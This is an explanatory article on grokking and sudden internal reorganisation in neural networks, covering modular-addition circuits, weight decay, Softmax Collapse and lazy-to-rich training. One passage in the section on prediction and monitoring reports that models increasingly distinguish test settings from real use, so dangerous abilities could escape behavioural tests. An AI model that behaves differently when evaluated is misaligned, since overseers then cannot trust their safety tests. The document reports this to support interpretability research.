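# Sudden reorganisation inside neural networks during training: is it real?

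## What would count as a sudden reorganisation inside a network?

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts in many small steps. The network often improves steadily, but sometimes its score barely changes for a long stretch of training and then climbs steeply. The best-known case is grokking, in which a network begins to answer unseen examples correctly long after it has fitted its training examples. People often describe such jumps in terms borrowed from human psychology, such as an insight, a eureka or an "aha" moment.

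A sudden reorganisation is a change in the structure of a network's internal representations that happens over a short span of training compared with the training before it. A jump in the network's score is a reason to look for such a change, but is not itself a reorganisation.

### How training works

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a network as layers of simple processing nodes, or "neurons", joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are called weights. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice, the ReLU, leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

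Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For every weight, the training program works out the gradient, which is how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. It then moves each weight the other way:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the step. Boston University's *Neural Networks I*, a set of lecture notes, works through one step for a network with one input, one hidden neuron and one output. The weights are 1 and −2, and the biases are 0.5 and 1. For an input of 1 the right answer is 0, but the network gives −2, so the loss (half the squared error) is 2. The gradients are 4 for the first weight and its bias, −3 for the second weight and −2 for its bias. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weights become 0.8 and −1.85 and the biases 0.3 and 1.1, which changes the network's answer to −0.935 and the loss to about 0.44.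 No weight or bias changed by more than 0.2, yet the loss fell by more than three quarters. The example shows that small changes to the weights can cause large changes in behaviour, though it proves little about large networks, because each weight has a large effect in a network this small.

Training repeats this step many times, usually on a small batch of examples at once. Developers keep some examples out of training to use as test data. The loss on the training data shows how well the network fits those examples, and accuracy on the test data shows whether that fit carries over to other examples.

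Many training runs also include weight decay, one of a family of methods that penalise large values. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step unless the gradient counteracts this. Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024) compare people with small networks in *Abrupt and Spontaneous Strategy Switches Emerge in Simple Regularised Neural Networks*, and point out that such penalties also suppress some inputs. Their networks use a penalty on absolute size, which is closely related to weight decay and pushes irrelevant quantities most strongly towards zero.

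Two runs of the same program can turn out differently, because chance decides the starting weights and the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes those choices, so researchers can repeat a run or deliberately vary it. To track changes during training, they save checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights at a given step. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) evaluate their smaller models every 50 steps from step 0 to step 950. A change that took thirty steps could fall entirely between two checkpoints and look instantaneous.

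Large language models are trained in stages. As Bengio and colleagues explain, pretraining on huge amounts of text comes first. Post-training then refines the result, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Using the finished model is called inference, and the weights ordinarily stay fixed while the model writes its answer.

### What a representation is

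A network turns its input into a pattern of internal activity, called a representation, and uses it to produce an answer. Dalhousie University's *Principles of Representation Learning* divides this process into an encoder, which maps the input to a representation, and a simple predictor, which maps the representation to an answer. In a network, the predictor is the final layer, or readout.

As a small example, consider a network whose inputs are the states of two light switches, each off (0) or on (1). It must output 1 if exactly one switch is on and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of the two inputs can do this, even with a bias added, so the network needs a hidden layer. Here are two networks that work.

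| Switches | Counting code (two neurons) | Lookup code (four neurons) | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| off, on | 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| on, off | 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| on, on | 2, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

In the counting code, one neuron gives the number of switches that are on, and the other gives that number minus one, or zero if the result would be negative. The readout takes the first and subtracts twice the second. "Off, on" and "on, off" produce the same pattern, so the code represents how many switches are on but not which. The lookup code has a separate neuron for each case, and its readout adds the two neurons that stand for a correct answer of 1. Both networks score 100%, so their answers to these four inputs can't distinguish them, although they organise the problem in quite different ways. A network that went from the lookup code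 to the counting code over a short part of its training would have reorganised suddenly.

### Insight in psychology

The idea that insight is a change in how a problem looks goes back to the Gestalt school, German psychologists of the early twentieth century who studied how people perceive organised wholes. One of them, Wolfgang Köhler, watched chimpanzees on Tenerife stack boxes to reach fruit. He counted a solution as insight if it was complete and fitted the whole layout of the situation. Gestalt psychologists compared the moment of insight to the flip of a Necker cube, a line drawing whose front face can suddenly become its back. When the cube flips, the viewer is organising the same lines in a different way.

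In a standard puzzle, nine dots form a square, and the solver has to join them all with four straight strokes without lifting the pencil. This is impossible if the strokes stay inside the square, so the solver has to see that the instructions don't forbid going outside it. Shupe (2024), in *The irreconcilability of insight*, lists three features that psychologists commonly use to characterise a solution like this: an impasse, often because the solver clings to a method that worked before; a restructuring, which is a shift in how the solver represents the problem; and an "aha" feeling, in which the solution arrives all at once, with surprise and often with pleasure and confidence.

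Psychologists disagree about how much of this is essential. *Intuition and Insight* describes a theory of representational change in which solvers impose constraints that the problem doesn't contain, and must reach an impasse before they can drop them and restructure the problem. Shupe cites more recent work by Hans Stuyck and co-authors, who argue that a full impasse accompanies insight less often than psychologists had thought. The "aha" feeling is an unreliable sign of insight because, according to *Real World Problem-Solving*, each can occur without the other. Researchers also still dispute whether insight is a special process or ordinary search through a large space of possibilities. *Deconstructing Insight*, a paper on brain activity during problem-solving, reports that the field has no agreed definition of insight.

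Restructuring is the element of insight that holds up best in these disputes, and the one that could apply to a network. Insight here means a change in how a solver represents a problem that makes it possible to solve, typically after an impasse and often with a feeling of "aha".

Applying the word "insight" to a new kind of subject has caused problems before. Experiments on people rely heavily on what participants say about their experience. Animals can't describe theirs, so researchers study tool use and string-pulling and ask whether simple association could explain the performance. Shupe argues that the two groups of researchers now study fundamentally different things under one name, and that cases should be compared only if they plausibly exercise the same capacity. Comparisons with networks have to meet that condition too. Language models add a complication that apes don't, because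 they produce fluent sentences about having an insight whether or not anything inside them resembles one.

### Three claims that share a word

When someone writes that a model "had an insight", they may mean that its weights changed quickly during training. The evidence for this claim comes from checkpoints saved over thousands or millions of training steps. The claim can apply equally to a network that outputs a single number and one that writes essays.

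An "aha" moment may instead be a change of approach within one answer. Many current models write out a reasoning trace before they answer. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro define an "aha" moment as a point in that trace where the model abandons its initial strategy for a qualitatively different one that improves performance. The typical cue is a phrase such as "wait, let's re-evaluate". The weights don't change during an answer, so such a shift can't itself be a reorganisation of the kind that training produces. Training may have made shifts more likely or more useful, but that claim needs separate evidence. Their formal definition makes this link to training explicit. A problem and a checkpoint qualify only if all earlier checkpoints mostly failed on the problem and seldom shifted approach on it, and if the current checkpoint's answers that contain a shift are right more often than its answers in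 general.

The third possibility is a self-report, in which the model generates text claiming that it had an insight. Self-reports are the easiest of the three to obtain. Language models train on human writing, which is full of people announcing that they have suddenly understood something, so a model can produce the announcement without the event. A self-report could still be accurate, but however fluent it is, someone has to check it against a record of the trace or of the training run.

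None of these claims implies another. A small network can reorganise without any outward sign, and a language model can write "aha" in every second answer while its weights stay the same.

### Four questions to put to any report

To count as sudden, a change must be faster than chance and the measurement method would produce on their own. A network that guesses on a test of 100 yes-or-no items will often score about five percentage points above or below 50% by luck. Widely spaced checkpoints can make a slow change look abrupt, and so can a scoring rule that gives no credit for partly correct answers. A claim of suddenness therefore needs a comparison. Löwe and colleagues make this comparison well. They fit a curve to each participant's accuracy, take its slope at the steepest point, and count a change as sudden only if that slope is steeper than any in a control group that had nothing to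 discover.

We can't tell from accuracy alone whether a network's internals have reorganised. In the light-switch example, suppose a network already has the counting code but its readout weights are all zero, so it answers 0 every time and scores 50%. Correcting the readout would make the score jump to 100% without changing the representation. A network could also replace its lookup code with the counting code, adjust the readout to match, and score 100% before and after, so a graph of accuracy would miss the reorganisation.

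Intervening on a network, for example by deleting a neuron, gives much better evidence that a new structure causes a new behaviour than detecting the structure with a probe does, or than the fact that the two appeared at about the same time. A probe is a small extra classifier, which researchers often train to read some piece of information out of a network's activity. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, caution that researchers must think carefully about what they may conclude from the mere presence of information. For example, if we add a third neuron to the counting network that copies the left-hand switch, and give it a readout weight of zero, a probe will find the copy, but deleting the neuron will change nothing. If we delete the second counting neuron instead, the answer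 for "on, on" goes from 0 to 2 while the other three stay right.

One test is whether what the network has learned works as a rule on new cases. A lookup table can cover all four combinations of two switches. Thirty switches have more than a billion combinations, so a network that must say whether an odd number are on will meet combinations that were not in its training. A table has no entry for these, but a procedure that counts the switches still works. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) places this problem at the centre of generalisation theory, the study of why networks with ample capacity can do well beyond their training sample. High accuracy on test data is only partial evidence of a rule, because developers usually draw the test data from the same source as the training data, and a shortcut that holds throughout that source will also pass. A better test uses cases where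 the rule and the likely shortcuts give different answers.

### Why prediction and monitoring depend on the answers

Barez and colleagues write that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Developers therefore have to find out afterwards, mostly by testing. If abilities build up gradually inside the network before they show in the score, a suitable progress measure (a quantity that tracks the build-up) could warn developers of a jump. If the internals themselves change within a short span, developers will have little warning, and a safety test at one checkpoint may be a poor guide to the next. If the jump came from the scoring rule, a better test would have removed the surprise without much extra effort.

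*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) surveys work on how internal structure forms during training. It treats the unpredictable arrival of abilities as one of the most significant risks in AI development, because a dangerous ability that appears without warning is much harder to contain than one that develops predictably. It proposes finding the levels of pretraining loss at which particular kinds of ability tend to appear, so that developers can prepare tests in advance. This depends on the thresholds being reliable, and a threshold found for one measure of an ability may not hold for another.

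Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous abilities could escape a test that relies on behaviour alone. Internal evidence might also catch what such a test misses, but only if the monitored structure is one the model actually uses. In the switch example, a monitor tracking the idle third neuron would give clear, steady readings while the counting neurons changed.

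## What changes inside a network that generalises long after memorising its data?

Small networks often grok when they learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, for example, 100 + 20 comes to 7. Researchers have worked out which structure a network uses to get its answers on this task, so they can follow that structure through training.

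### The discovery of grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to fill in arithmetic tables. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, where x divided by y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y on a 97-hour clock. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. They trained the network on half of the 9,312 possible equations and tested it on the rest.

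Accuracy on the training equations was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up, so the improvement lasted several times as long as the delay before it. This run is therefore better evidence of late generalisation than of a sudden change.

The delay depended heavily on the share of data used for training. On a table of the ways to rearrange five objects, with 25–30% of the equations in training, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With larger shares, training and test accuracy rose closer together. On some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, networks did not generalise within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the table. Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights of networks that had learned modular addition,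 and in some of these networks the numbers lay around a circle.

### How the network adds with angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what the circle is for. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each training step was one epoch (a full pass through the training data). Test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs.

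The network turns each number into an angle. With modulus P, the number a becomes the angle 360° × k × a / P, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The network represents this angle by its cosine and sine, which give a position on a circle. The middle layers then combine the positions of the two inputs using the standard identities for adding angles:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

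sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

A full turn leads back to the starting point, so sums that pass P wrap around without any extra step. The readout gives each candidate answer a raw score, or logit, equal to the cosine of the gap between the combined angle and the candidate's angle. That cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only for the right answer, where the gap is zero.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1, so that each unit is worth 360°/7, or about 51.4°. The number 5 sits at 257.1°, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. The number 4 sits at 205.7°, with cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The first identity gives (−0.22 × −0.90) − (−0.97 × −0.43) = 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. Those are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, which is the position of 2. The answer is right, because 9 − 7 = 2. The readout's scores for all seven candidates are:

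| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score with k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to give 2 the highest score, but 1 and 3 are close behind. Adding a second frequency widens the lead from 0.38 to 1.60, because the wrong answers that score high at one frequency score low at the other. Extra frequencies matter much more with a modulus of 113, where the best wrong answer scores 0.998 at any single frequency. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

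### Evidence that this circuit does the work

Nanda and colleagues found repeating wave patterns throughout the network. Of the 512 neurons in its middle layer, 433 closely followed a simple function of a single frequency. The network might not use these patterns, just as it might not use information that a probe successfully detects.

Nanda and colleagues checked this with ablations, in which they removed a component and measured the change in test loss. The intact network's loss was about 0.00000024. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the output scores raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%. In the middle layer's activity, ten directions carry the cosine and sine for the five frequencies. Keeping only those directions halved the loss. Deleting them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by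 giving all 113 answers equal probability. The network's performance depends on the circuit, and the rest of the network contributes almost nothing.

Four more runs with different seeds produced the same algorithm with different frequencies. So did networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs, which generalised at once. A network can therefore learn this circuit without grokking, and any explanation of grokking has to account for what delays the circuit when data are scarce. These results do not settle whether networks trained in other ways find other algorithms for the same sum.

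### What moved before test accuracy did

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could go back through training and look for its parts. They defined two progress measures:

- Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything from the output scores except the key frequencies (and a constant). It shows how well the network would do if it used only the circuit.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training data after deleting only the key frequencies. Memorised answers are spread over many frequencies and hardly suffer from the deletion, so a high excluded loss means that the network has come to rely on the circuit even for examples it had memorised.

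They also tracked the total size of the weights and how concentrated the weights were on a few frequencies. Training fell into three stages.

| Measure | Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (epochs 1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (epochs 9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | stays high | stays high | drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | stays high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
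| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Concentration on few frequencies | roughly flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |

During circuit formation, the network gradually shifts from looking up its training answers to computing them. Training loss stays flat because both methods give the right answer. Test loss also stays flat because the memorising components still add large errors to the scores for unseen pairs. If experimenters remove those errors, they can see the network generalising before its ordinary test accuracy rises. In the cleanup stage, weight decay removes the memorising components and test accuracy jumps.

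The circuit took about 8,000 epochs to form after only 1,400 epochs of memorising, so its formation doesn't count as a sudden reorganisation. Cleanup, which removes the old solution after most of the new one is in place, is the fastest change and a better candidate. During cleanup, the total size of the weights drops sharply, and the weights concentrate quickly on the key frequencies.

These measures are less useful for forecasting. As Barez and colleagues point out, researchers typically derive a progress measure from the finished network and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues picked their five frequencies this way. They mention a variant that tries all 56 possible frequencies and takes the worst excluded loss. It gives similar curves but still requires knowing that the network will use frequencies at all. They also had no way to predict when the jump would come.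 All five seeds had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400 but went through the later stages at different times.

### Why the circuit displaces the memorised answers

The network already fits its training data, so it isn't obvious why training should replace one solution with another. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that the two solutions differ in efficiency. The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the network gives its right answers higher scores, so it pushes the weights up, while weight decay pushes them down. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same scores with a smaller parameter norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights).

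Suppose a memorising circuit needs a norm of 30 to reach a given level of confidence, and a generalising circuit needs a norm of 20 to reach the same level. The penalty is proportional to half the squared norm, which is 450 for the memorising circuit and 200 for the generalising one. Training can therefore lower the total loss by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one, even when the network already gets every training answer right.

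Varma and colleagues argue that three conditions together are sufficient for grokking: the network can reach both a generalising and a memorising circuit, the generalising one is more efficient, and it is slower to learn. They built a simulation in which two fixed lookup tables stood in for the circuits and training adjusted only their strengths. With all three conditions in place, the simulation grokked. When they made the generalising table less efficient, test loss never fell, and when both tables learned at the same speed, test loss fell from the start. The simulation shows that the conditions can produce grokking's loss curves, but not that they do so in a real network. Varma and colleagues also leave open why the trigonometric circuit is slow to learn.

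The predictions about the amount of data are a better test. A memorising circuit has to store more with each extra training example, while a circuit that computes the answer needs no change. So there should be a critical amount of data below which memorising needs smaller weights than computing the answer. To check this, "Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" compares networks trained on random labels, which can only be memorised, with networks trained on enough data that almost all of the output came from the trigonometric circuit. The memorising networks needed larger weights as the data grew, and the generalising networks did not.

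Two new effects followed from the idea of a critical size:

- In ungrokking, a network that has generalised perfectly goes back to memorising. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table for addition modulo 113 and then continued on only part of it. Below a certain size, test accuracy fell to near zero, although the networks had seen no new examples. The threshold was the same at every strength of weight decay, as they had predicted.
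- In semi-grokking, a network near the critical size generalises late and only partly. In one run test accuracy settled at 83%. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly showed the effect by the end of training, and others hovered at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

Ungrokking is the stronger result, because a theory in which networks find the right answer given enough time would not predict it. The evidence for semi-grokking is thinner, and Varma and colleagues' theory allowed for it but did not require it. They also suggest that the usual jump is sharp because these tasks seem to have no circuits of intermediate quality between memorising and generalising. Tasks that combine many skills probably do have such intermediate circuits.

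### How much depends on weight decay

If efficiency drives the change, stronger weight decay should speed it up, and within limits it does. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs at each of eight settings on arithmetic modulo 97. No run grokked at a weight decay of 0.01 or below. Every run grokked between 0.1 and 1.0, and the average time to grok fell by a factor of about six over that range. At 2.0, three of the ten runs grokked, very late, and at 5.0 none did. The paper's theory predicts a time inversely proportional to weight decay, after a correction for how much the weights shrink. The corrected time should be constant, but it fell by about 30% between 0.1 and 1.0, so the law is only approximate.

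*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) finds a similar pattern on a much larger grid of 84 by 90 settings, where the time to generalise is inversely proportional to the learning rate multiplied by the weight decay. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) derives an explanation for such a pattern in linear models. Some combinations of weights affect the answers to new examples but not to the training examples. Once the network fits its training data, the loss does not change these combinations, and only weight decay shrinks them. In the simplest case, a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1 remove 0.1% of the error per step, so the error halves in about 690 steps. Halving it takes ten times as long with a tenth of the weight decay.

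But weight decay can't be the whole explanation. The network in Power and colleagues' million-step run grokked without it, although the transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained failed to grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that grokking without weight decay makes their account incomplete, and speculate that ordinary training also has a mild built-in bias towards efficient circuits.

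Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that one reason networks without weight decay often fail to generalise is the limited precision with which computers store numbers. The network converts its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. In the common 32-bit format, adding anything smaller than about 0.00000012 to 1 leaves exactly 1. Once the right answer's score leads the others by roughly 16, adding their terms no longer changes the total. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and so is the part of the gradient that comes from the right answer. Prieto and colleagues call this Softmax Collapse.

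Networks drift towards this point because scaling up their scores is an easy way to reduce the loss. When every training answer is right, multiplying all the scores by a constant greater than one makes the network more confident without changing any answer. Prieto and colleagues found that this scaling dominates the updates after memorisation. It delays generalisation and, if unchecked, leads to collapse and stops learning. Weight decay helps partly because it limits this scaling.

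They tested the explanation by intervening:

- They changed the number format. Generalisation stopped when collapse began, which was earlier with 32-bit numbers than with 64-bit numbers. On some datasets the network had already started to generalise when it got stuck.
- They replaced softmax with StableMax, a function that grows linearly rather than exponentially for positive scores. Networks then grokked without any regularisation, on 40% of the pairs modulo 113, where the ordinary version had stayed at chance.
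- They removed the scaling component from each update. Networks then generalised quickly, without the long plateau.

The second result also counts against an earlier explanation of grokking. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) attributed grokking to a mismatch between how training loss and test loss depend on the size of the weights, so that a network with large weights fits its data quickly but generalises only once the weights have shrunk. In the StableMax runs the weights grew substantially while the network generalised, so shrinking weights are not necessary for grokking, though they may still be how it usually happens with weight decay.

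Even the input format affects whether test accuracy lags behind training accuracy. The standard set-up gives every number its own input neuron, which makes memorising easy. When Prieto and colleagues gave each number a random 14-digit binary code instead, training and test accuracy rose together, without weight decay. The arithmetic was the same, so the plateau can't depend only on the task.

### Grokking without a representation to reorganise

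Some models grok although they have no hidden layers. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, prove that ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay, can fit its training data early, fail on new data for a long time and eventually generalise. Adjusting the training settings can lengthen or remove the delay. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also report grokking in linear regression, and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts new values from their similarity to known ones. A linear regression only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up. It has no internal representation that could reorganise, so its grokking curve must have another cause. For modular addition, the evidence of reorganisation comes from the ablations and the progress measures.

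Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, show how little a model needs to grok. Each of their setups has one faint input that always gives the right answer and hundreds of inputs that are pure noise. The useful input is present from the start, so the model only has to increase its weight. The noise weights adjust quickly and fit accidental patterns in the training examples, so training accuracy is high early on. The weight on the faint input grows slowly because a weak signal produces small gradients, and test accuracy rises only when that input outweighs the noise. This happens without weight decay. With 400 examples, 360 noise inputs and a signal a hundredth the size of the noise, a weight decay of just 0.001 prevents the model from ever reaching 95% test accuracy. Gning and Dohmatob warn that similar-looking learning curves can come from different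 mechanisms.

### Which explanations remain, and how common grokking is

*A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) reviews 45 papers and related works, and concludes that no single mechanism fully explains grokking. There is most evidence against the explanation that training moves at random among solutions that fit the data until it reaches one that generalises. Experiments on a related task found no lucky starting points but did find hidden progress during the plateau, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition. There is also evidence against the weight-size explanation, since one researcher observed grokking even with a penalty that pushed the weights up.

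Several explanations are still debated, including competition between sub-networks, a general drift towards simpler solutions, numerical errors, and a shift from "lazy" training, in which the network barely moves from its starting weights, to "rich" training, in which it learns new features. Bertolotti and Cazzola stress that these mechanisms are compatible and may operate at different stages of one training run. They don't discuss the efficiency account of Varma and colleagues, which is a more specific version of competition between sub-networks. They list eight works that find weight decay unnecessary for generalisation and three that find it necessary. The results on numerical errors could explain part of this disagreement, because whether a network needs weight decay may depend on its loss function, number format and amount of data.

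Researchers have also found grokking outside arithmetic, but there is much less evidence for it there. The survey lists 19 works on modular addition, seven on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and one or two each on colour photographs, film reviews, the properties of small molecules, and questions that require combining two facts. Some of these cases also needed special conditions. Liu and colleagues deliberately induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and Prieto and colleagues used only 200 training images in their MNIST experiments. Large language models raise different questions because they see much of their training data only once.

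## Is the internal change as sudden as the jump in test accuracy?

In networks trained on modular addition, researchers could see the trigonometric circuit forming before test accuracy rose because they already knew which circuit to look for. Most tasks have no known circuit, so to answer the question more generally, researchers need measures that work on any network. The main hypothesis to test with these measures is the lazy-to-rich account, one of the explanations of grokking that researchers still debate.

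### The lazy-to-rich account

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that a network groks when it fits its training data first and learns useful features later. Features are the quantities that the hidden neurons compute from the input. In lazy training they stay close to their random starting values and the network fits the data through tiny adjustments to many weights, whereas in rich training they change to suit the task. Random features can be good enough to fit the training examples but not to predict new ones, so test loss stays high until the features adapt.

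While training is lazy, a straight-line approximation describes the network well:

output ≈ starting output + sum over all weights of (starting slope × change in weight)

A weight's starting slope is how steeply the network's output rises when that weight increases slightly at the start of training. In lazy training these slopes barely change, so the network behaves like a linear regression on a fixed set of features.

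Kumar and colleagues control laziness by subtracting the network's starting output from its current output and multiplying the result by a scale factor, α. Suppose a network has one weight, which starts at 1, its output is α × (weight − 1), and the right answer is 1. With α = 1, the weight has to double to produce the right answer, but with α = 100 it only has to reach 1.01, an internal change of 1%.

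Kumar and colleagues' main example is a small network that learns to output half the square of a weighted sum of its inputs. With D inputs, a network that keeps its initial features needs on the order of D² examples to generalise, while one that adapts its features needs about D. Between those amounts, the network can generalise only by adapting its features. They found that it began by fitting the data with a roughly linear function, which raised the test loss. After about 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, its weights began to line up with the right combination of inputs, and the test loss then fell. This happened without weight decay, while the total size of the weights grew.

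On this account, grokking requires starting features that suit the task badly, a network that starts out lazy, and enough data to generalise eventually but not so much that training and test loss fall together. Changing α lengthened or removed the delay in the small network, on handwritten digits, and in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. This is good evidence that laziness controls the delay, but weaker evidence about what happens during it, because the transformer's features may still have changed in that time.

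On a strict reading of the account, representations should not improve until test accuracy starts to rise, and should then improve quickly. Supporters need not go that far, because a reorganisation can happen late and still be gradual. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the rich phase as much slower than the lazy one, and *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) mathematically derives a fast first phase and a slower second phase. The second paper also cites earlier findings that the transition comes later and is less sharp without weight decay.

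### Measuring the encoder and the readout separately

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, tested the strict reading. They tracked each network's encoder (everything before the final layer) and its readout separately through training on three tasks:

- addition modulo 113
- composing two rearrangements of five objects, where the network must name the rearrangement that results from doing one after the other
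- sparse parity, where each input is a list of 40 values, all either 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them (the network is not told which three)

For each task they trained a transformer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network of fully connected layers, with three seeds each.

Their main measure of the encoder is the critical dimension. All the inputs with the same correct answer form a cloud of points in the network's representation. To compare two clouds, one can project them onto a smaller number of randomly chosen dimensions, much as a solid object casts a flat shadow, and check whether a flat boundary still separates them. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which a flat boundary separates the clouds in at least half of the random projections. A low value means the clouds are well separated.

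A linear probe measures something different from critical dimension, because it uses the single best boundary. Suppose two clouds of points have their centres at −1 and 1 on a horizontal axis, and each has a horizontal standard deviation of 0.5. A vertical boundary puts 97.7% of the points on the correct side, however far the clouds stretch vertically. Now suppose the points are projected onto a line at 45 degrees. If the vertical standard deviation is 0.1, the best threshold on that line still classifies 97.5% correctly. If it is 5, the best threshold classifies only 57.9% correctly. The probe would score both pairs of clouds equally, but the second pair has a higher critical dimension.

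To check the network's readout, Chou and colleagues freeze the encoder and train a fresh readout, the probe, on the same training examples with strong weight decay. They then compare its accuracy with that of the original readout. If the probe does much better on test data, the encoder holds usable structure that the original readout does not use.

### How much changed before test accuracy rose

The critical dimension fell throughout training. Depending on the task and architecture, about 20% to 80% of its total fall on training data came before test accuracy began to rise. On test data, the share was about 5% to 50%. Chou and colleagues counted test accuracy as rising once it passed 5% of its final maximum, or 60% for parity, where guessing gives 50%. The 5% threshold used for addition and permutations is low, so the early share on those tasks does not include declines from when the rise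 was well under way.

These results contradict the strict reading, at least for these networks. The further claim that representation learning is gradual has less support. At the low end of the test range, 95% of the improvement came during or after the jump. The test figures matter more than the training figures, because a network could separate its training examples by memorising them. The share of improvement before the jump also includes the period when the network was still fitting its training data, so not all of it is hidden progress on the plateau.

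A share of the total fall is also a poor measure of speed. Suppose 20% of the fall comes over a plateau of 1,000 epochs and 60% comes over a jump of 100 epochs. The representation changes throughout, but thirty times faster during the jump. Showing that the change is gradual would require comparing these rates in individual runs as well as in averages, since averaging can smooth out sudden steps. The parity transformer, one of the six combinations, is also weak evidence either way because it grokked with only one of its three seeds.

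The critical dimension also doesn't show which algorithm a network uses. It measures how well the answers separate, so it could fall steadily while the network switched algorithms. It also covers only the input to the final layer, so it could miss an abrupt change in an earlier layer. Chou and colleagues leave the earlier layers to future work. This gap may matter more in deeper networks. Lin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Network dynamics-based framework for understanding deep neural networks*, describe learning phases layer by layer and report that deep and shallow networks grok by different mechanisms.

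### Whether a fast readout causes the delay

Chou and colleagues argue that the plateau occurs because the readout learns faster than the encoder, fitting the training examples before the encoder can support generalisation. They measured how strongly the representations group examples by answer, which indicates how fast a new readout could begin to learn from them. During the plateau, this grouping was much stronger for training examples than for test examples, and the gap closed as the network generalised. In versions of the same tasks without grokking, the gap was substantially smaller.

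But the measure uses only the representations and the correct answers, not the readout's weights. The gap could mean that the encoder has organised the training examples better than the test examples. It is therefore consistent with a biased readout but doesn't establish that the readout is the cause.

This explanation does not hold for every network. Kumar and colleagues fixed every readout weight at 1 in a small network, so its readout could not learn, and the network still grokked. The delay in that network must come from the features.

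It is also unclear how lazy the networks in *Two Speeds of Learning* were initially. One appendix says that a large output scale makes training rich, while another, following Kumar and colleagues, says that it makes training lazy. If the networks did not start out lazy, their early progress shows that a network can grok without a lazy phase, but it does not refute the account for networks that have one.

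### Delayed generalisation on handwritten digits

A late rise in test accuracy can also follow a period in which training made the representations worse. Chou and colleagues repeated Liu and colleagues' MNIST experiment, using 1,000 of the 60,000 training images, multiplying the starting weights by six and training for 200,000 epochs. Test accuracy stayed low for a long time and ended at around 80%. They point out that a support vector machine, an older method that separates classes by the widest possible gap, easily reaches about 98% on MNIST, though a fair comparison would also limit it to 1,000 images.

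Before test accuracy rose, the linear probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension increased, so the encoder was getting worse. At the same time, the gap between training and test accuracy was much larger for the network than for the probe, so the network's own readout was overfitting. With ordinary starting weights and 10,000 images, the delay and both warning signs disappeared. Because this comparison changed the weights and the amount of data together, we can't tell how much each contributed.

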